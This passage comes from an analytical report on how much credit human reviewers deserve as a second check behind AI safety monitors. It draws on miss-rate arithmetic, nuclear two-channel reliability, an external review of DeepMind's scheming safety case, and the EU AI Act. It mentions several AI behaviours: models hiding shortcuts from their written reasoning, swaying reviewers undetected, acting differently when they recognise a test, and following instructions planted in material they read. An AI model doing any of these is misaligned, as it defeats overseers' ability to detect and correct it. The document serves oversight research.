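The table also assumes that a person looks at every output, which is expensive. To compare this arrangement with others, suppose a system produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. The monitor flags 990 of these and mistakenly flags 1% of the harmless outputs, or 9,990. The last two columns below show how many harmful outputs get through.

| Arrangement | Outputs reviewed | Zero dependence | High dependence |
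|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer, and the monitor blocks what it flags | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Reviewer sees only flagged outputs and can release them | 10,980 | 109 | 60 |
| Reviewer sees a random 5% without the monitor's verdict, and either can block | 50,000 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Reviewer sees everything, and either can block | 1,000,000 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Reviewer sees everything and has the last word | 1,000,000 | 100 | 55 |

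Suppose a monitor flags 990 of 1,000 harmful outputs, and a human reviews only the flagged ones. The reviewer can't catch the 10 that the monitor missed. If the reviewer also wrongly releases 1 in 10 of the flagged harmful outputs, another 99 get through. The total miss rate is then 0.109, compared with 0.01 if the monitor had blocked everything it flagged.

Such a reviewer may still be worth employing, because most flags are false alarms. If the reviewer also misjudges 1 in 10 of those, the number of harmless outputs blocked falls from 9,990 to about 1,000, which benefits users. But an analyst who counts this reviewer as a second barrier against harm is assuming that the risk has gone down when it has gone up.

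Deference to the monitor makes this arrangement safer. At high dependence, the reviewer releases only 1 in 20 of the correctly flagged outputs, so about 60 harmful outputs get through instead of 109, but about 5,500 harmless outputs stay blocked. Requiring two reviewers to agree before releasing an output would also help. About 20 harmful outputs would get through if the reviewers' errors were independent, and about 64 if there were high dependence between the two reviewers.

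A reviewer who checks a random 5% of outputs sees only 1 in 20 of the monitor's misses. The reviewer catches nine-tenths of those, so the miss rate falls from 0.01 to about 0.0096. Dependence hardly affects this result. If the review happens after the outputs have gone out, it doesn't stop even the ones the reviewer catches.

Sampling is more useful for finding a fault that repeats. Suppose the monitor always misses one kind of harmful output, and users keep producing it. Each such output has a 4.5% chance of being sampled and caught, so there is a 99% chance that the reviewer catches at least one of the first 100. The company can then correct the monitor. Sampling doesn't help when even one harmful output is unacceptable, and it fails if the reviewer is as likely as the monitor to miss that kind of output.

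When the reviewer sees everything along with the monitor's verdict, the result depends on how much the reviewer defers to that verdict. The experiments described earlier gave dependence weights from zero, for a few experts, to about 0.67. With weights of 0.31 to 0.67, 3.8 to 7 of the 1,000 harmful outputs would get through, so the reviewer would reduce the monitor's misses by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. Under Easterling's alternative, with the odds factor of 3.8 from the mammogram experiment, about 3 would get through, a reduction by a factor of 3.3. None of these figures comes from people reviewing AI outputs for harm.

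The more favourable figures are doubtful because harmful outputs would reach the reviewer so rarely. After the monitor removes what it flags, about 1 in 99,000 of the remaining outputs is harmful. At ten seconds per output, a reviewer would read for about 275 hours, or seven working weeks, between one harmful output and the next. A reviewer who misses 1 in 10 harmful outputs in a test where they are common may well miss far more when they are this rare.

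The last row of the table shows why it matters who makes the final decision. If the reviewer can release anything the monitor flags, the monitor adds no protection and the overall miss rate is the reviewer's own, which is 1 in 10 at zero dependence. With the same two safeguards and the same outputs, a company that lets the reviewer overrule flags could therefore let through 100 times as many harmful outputs as one that doesn't.

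### When both read the same record

Dependence can be strong even if the reviewer never learns the monitor's verdict. Many AI models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act, and both the monitor and the reviewer may rely on that text to judge the model's behavior. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, which describes a small training run in which a model increasingly took shortcuts without mentioning them in its written reasoning. If the written reasoning omits a harmful step, neither the monitor nor the reviewer can find it there, just as the valve label misled both the worker and the checker.

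Suppose half of the monitor's misses happen for this reason. The reviewer also misses all of those, and about 1 in 10 of the rest. The joint miss rate is then roughly

0.005 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0055.

This equals the result for high dependence, although the reviewer hasn't deferred to anyone. Extra reviewers who read the same record could never bring the rate below 0.005. Testers would also miss the problem if they planted harmful examples with complete records.

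A reviewer with different evidence could do better, for example with a log of the files an AI agent changed or the payments it made, provided the agent can't edit the log. But Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, warn of a circular dependence if AI systems help to build the monitors and logging software that people later use to oversee AI. A fault in the model that wrote the logging code could then leave gaps in the log meant to reveal that fault.

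Summaries create a similar problem. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe how an AI system can turn a weakly supported finding into a polished document that no longer shows any uncertainty, or cite sources that lend authority to a conclusion they don't support. A reviewer who reads only the document has little reason to object. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend showing reviewers the exact passages the system relied on and separating evidence from inference. Their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't measure how much this would help.

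### When is it valid to multiply?

Designers of automatic safety systems face the same question about pairs of machines. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2011) found a condition under which an analyst can safely multiply two probabilities. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many to claim credibly that it has no faults, so its reliability target was only that it fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

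If two complex systems each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, the analyst can't simply multiply the two rates to get 1 in a million, because of the covariance described in the previous section. But a very simple system might have no design faults at all. For such a system, the analyst can ask how likely it is to contain any fault, instead of how often it fails. Littlewood and Rushby prove that

P(both fail) ≤ P(first fails on a demand) × P(second contains a fault).

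The proof has three steps:

- A system without faults never fails, so both can fail together only if the first fails and the second contains a fault.
- To be cautious, assume that a faulty second system fails every time the first one does.
- Whether the second system contains a fault is the same on every demand. The first system's failure on one demand, however hard, therefore gives no information about it, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

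If the first system fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the second contains a fault, both fail on at most 1 demand in 100,000.

A human reviewer doesn't meet this condition. The reviewer's 0.1 is the failure rate on individual outputs, but the inequality is stated in terms of the probability that the reviewer would ever miss one. For someone who misses 1 in 10, that probability is 1, so the bound becomes 0.01 × 1, the same as with no reviewer. The reviewer may still catch many of the monitor's misses, because the second step of the proof is a worst-case bound. But the proof doesn't justify multiplying 0.01 by 0.1, so the analyst has to find out how often the two fail together.

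A simple rule enforced outside the AI model comes closer to meeting the condition. Suppose a payment system rejects any transfer above a fixed limit, whatever the model requests. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that engineers made a mistake in the rule, and the monitor misses 1 harmful transfer in 100, at most 1 in 10,000 harmful transfers above the limit gets through. The rule doesn't stop harmful transfers at or below the limit. Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend keeping authorisation outside the model, mainly because an attacker can hide instructions in material the model reads.

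Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance, C, for causes that could defeat both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what they are meant to prevent. The estimate is then approximately

C + P(first fails) × P(second contains a fault).

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which matches both a recommended limit for common-cause faults in British nuclear systems and the minimum joint HEP in the US guidance described earlier. A value this small would be hard to defend for most AI monitors, because people often disagree about whether an output is harmful, whereas the conditions for shutting down a reactor are few and engineers have studied them closely.

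### Human oversight in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Part of the argument relied on human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under comparable oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. It then used tests to argue that the model lacked that level of stealth.

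Barrett and five colleagues each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's safety case, and found its claim about oversight poorly supported. DeepMind described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph saying that companies' oversight of employees had historically been enough. The safety case didn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut it down. DeepMind had acknowledged that oversight of AI might be weaker than oversight of people, for example because there is so much code to review. But the safety case didn't quantify the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

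Barrett and colleagues cite two accidents to show that ordinary oversight can fail. Neither accident required anyone to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 faulty trading software at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

These examples refute a claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but they don't show how often oversight fails, because nobody has counted the updates that reviewers stopped. The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike failure meets it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

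Barrett and colleagues also argue that overseeing AI differs from overseeing employees because a model works faster, produces more than people can realistically read, and can make the same mistake across many copies at once. Reviewers are also open to persuasion. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. If a reviewer were swayed that often on the outputs a monitor missed, and missed 1 in 10 of the rest, the joint miss rate would be between 0.0042 and 0.0060, close to the figure for high dependence. The comparison is rough because the tests measured influence on decisions rather than the review of flagged or unflagged outputs, and time pressure may explain some of the effect.

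The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and worked mainly from its published paper. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They also deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. DeepMind may have had better, unpublished evidence about its oversight.

According to Barrett and colleagues, systems that could cause severe harm typically need evidence of failure probabilities around 1 in a billion. If that target applied to each output, a monitor and an independent reviewer who together miss 1 harmful output in 1,000 would meet it only if the model produced severely harmful outputs less than once in a million outputs. High dependence between the reviewer's misses and the monitor's would lower that limit to about once in 5.5 million. The reviewer reduces the number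 of missed harmful outputs by at most a factor of ten, so most of the case for safety would have to come from elsewhere.

Barrett and colleagues want developers to set numerical targets for reducing risk and to estimate how much risk remains. Where an argument depends on human review, they also ask for sample logs, examples of failures and near-misses, and evidence that people carried out the controls. But in a foreword to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2026), India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

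### Human oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Oversight must be in proportion to the risk, but the article sets no minimum detection rate for reviewers.

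An organisation could therefore comply with all of this and still have no evidence about how many of the system's errors its reviewers catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the law requires awareness of the bias rather than a reduction in it. The law also puts this duty on the provider who builds the system, although the deployer who uses it controls many causes of the bias, such as how work is arranged. Deployers do have to assign overseers with the necessary skills. Awareness alone may not achieve much. In the Pakistani trial described earlier, physicians who had taken a course on evaluating AI output still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong.

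Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because showing that a reviewer was biased often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. This problem is serious for a single disputed decision but less so for a review process as a whole, because an organisation can give its reviewers test cases with known answers. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's accompanying technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias. Those standards could also include tests of this kind.

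The law requires two human reviewers for one use of AI, which is identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 1 false match in 10, both wrongly confirm 1 in 100 if their errors are independent, but 5.5 in 100 at high dependence. The word "separately" suggests that each reviewer should look at the evidence personally, but the article has no rule on whether the second may know the first one's answer. EU or national law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

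These duties are not yet in force. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the standalone high-risk systems listed in the Act, but did not change the oversight duty. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028.

### Credit before and after measurement

The best argument for giving reviewers credit is that they may have information the monitor lacks. Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete a database on a test server. The monitor classifies the command as routine, but the reviewer knows that a colleague moved live customer records there the day before. If half of the monitor's misses are like this, and the reviewer misses only 1 in 20 of them, review lowers the miss rate from 0.01 to 0.003, even if the reviewer misses 55% of the rest. Giving no credit would ignore this threefold reduction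 in risk and might lead managers to cut an effective safeguard.

People can also limit harm after it begins. Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so someone who stopped the trading after five minutes might have prevented most of the loss. An analyst should count limiting harm separately from detection, because it reduces the size of an accident rather than the chance of one. A stop button is of little use if an agent can finish the damage before anyone notices, or if the person watching has no authority to press it.

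Kasneci and Kasneci warn, however, that organisations can keep human oversight in name while reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to challenge a system. They also expect reliance on the system to grow with each satisfactory result, since serious failures are too rare to correct it. Credit for human review that was reasonable at first could then become too high without any visible sign of change. They recommend an independent verification channel for high-risk actions instead of a simple confirmation by the user.

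Giving a reviewer no credit until someone has measured their performance is usually the cautious choice, as it is in a THERP event tree. But if the reviewer can release outputs that the monitor flagged, leaving the reviewer out of the calculation makes the system look safer than it is. In the earlier example, the analyst would report a miss rate of 0.01 when the true rate was 0.109. An analyst should always include the reviewer's power to release outputs, even when giving no credit for catching bad ones.

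A modest test can justify some credit. If reviewers caught all 14 of 14 planted outputs that the monitor had missed, the calculation in the previous section would support a miss rate below 20% for the reviewers on such outputs. With a monitor that misses 1 in 100, the joint miss rate would be at most 0.002, a fivefold reduction. Catching five out of five would support only a twofold reduction. Gathering the same evidence from a blind 5% sample of ordinary work would take much longer. In the earlier example, the sample includes on average one monitor miss for every two million outputs produced, so collecting 14 misses would take about 28 million outputs, of which the company would have to review 1.4 million.

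The planted outputs also have to resemble the model's outputs in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, catching every harmful output it produces there is little evidence that a reviewer would catch the harmful outputs it produces in real use.
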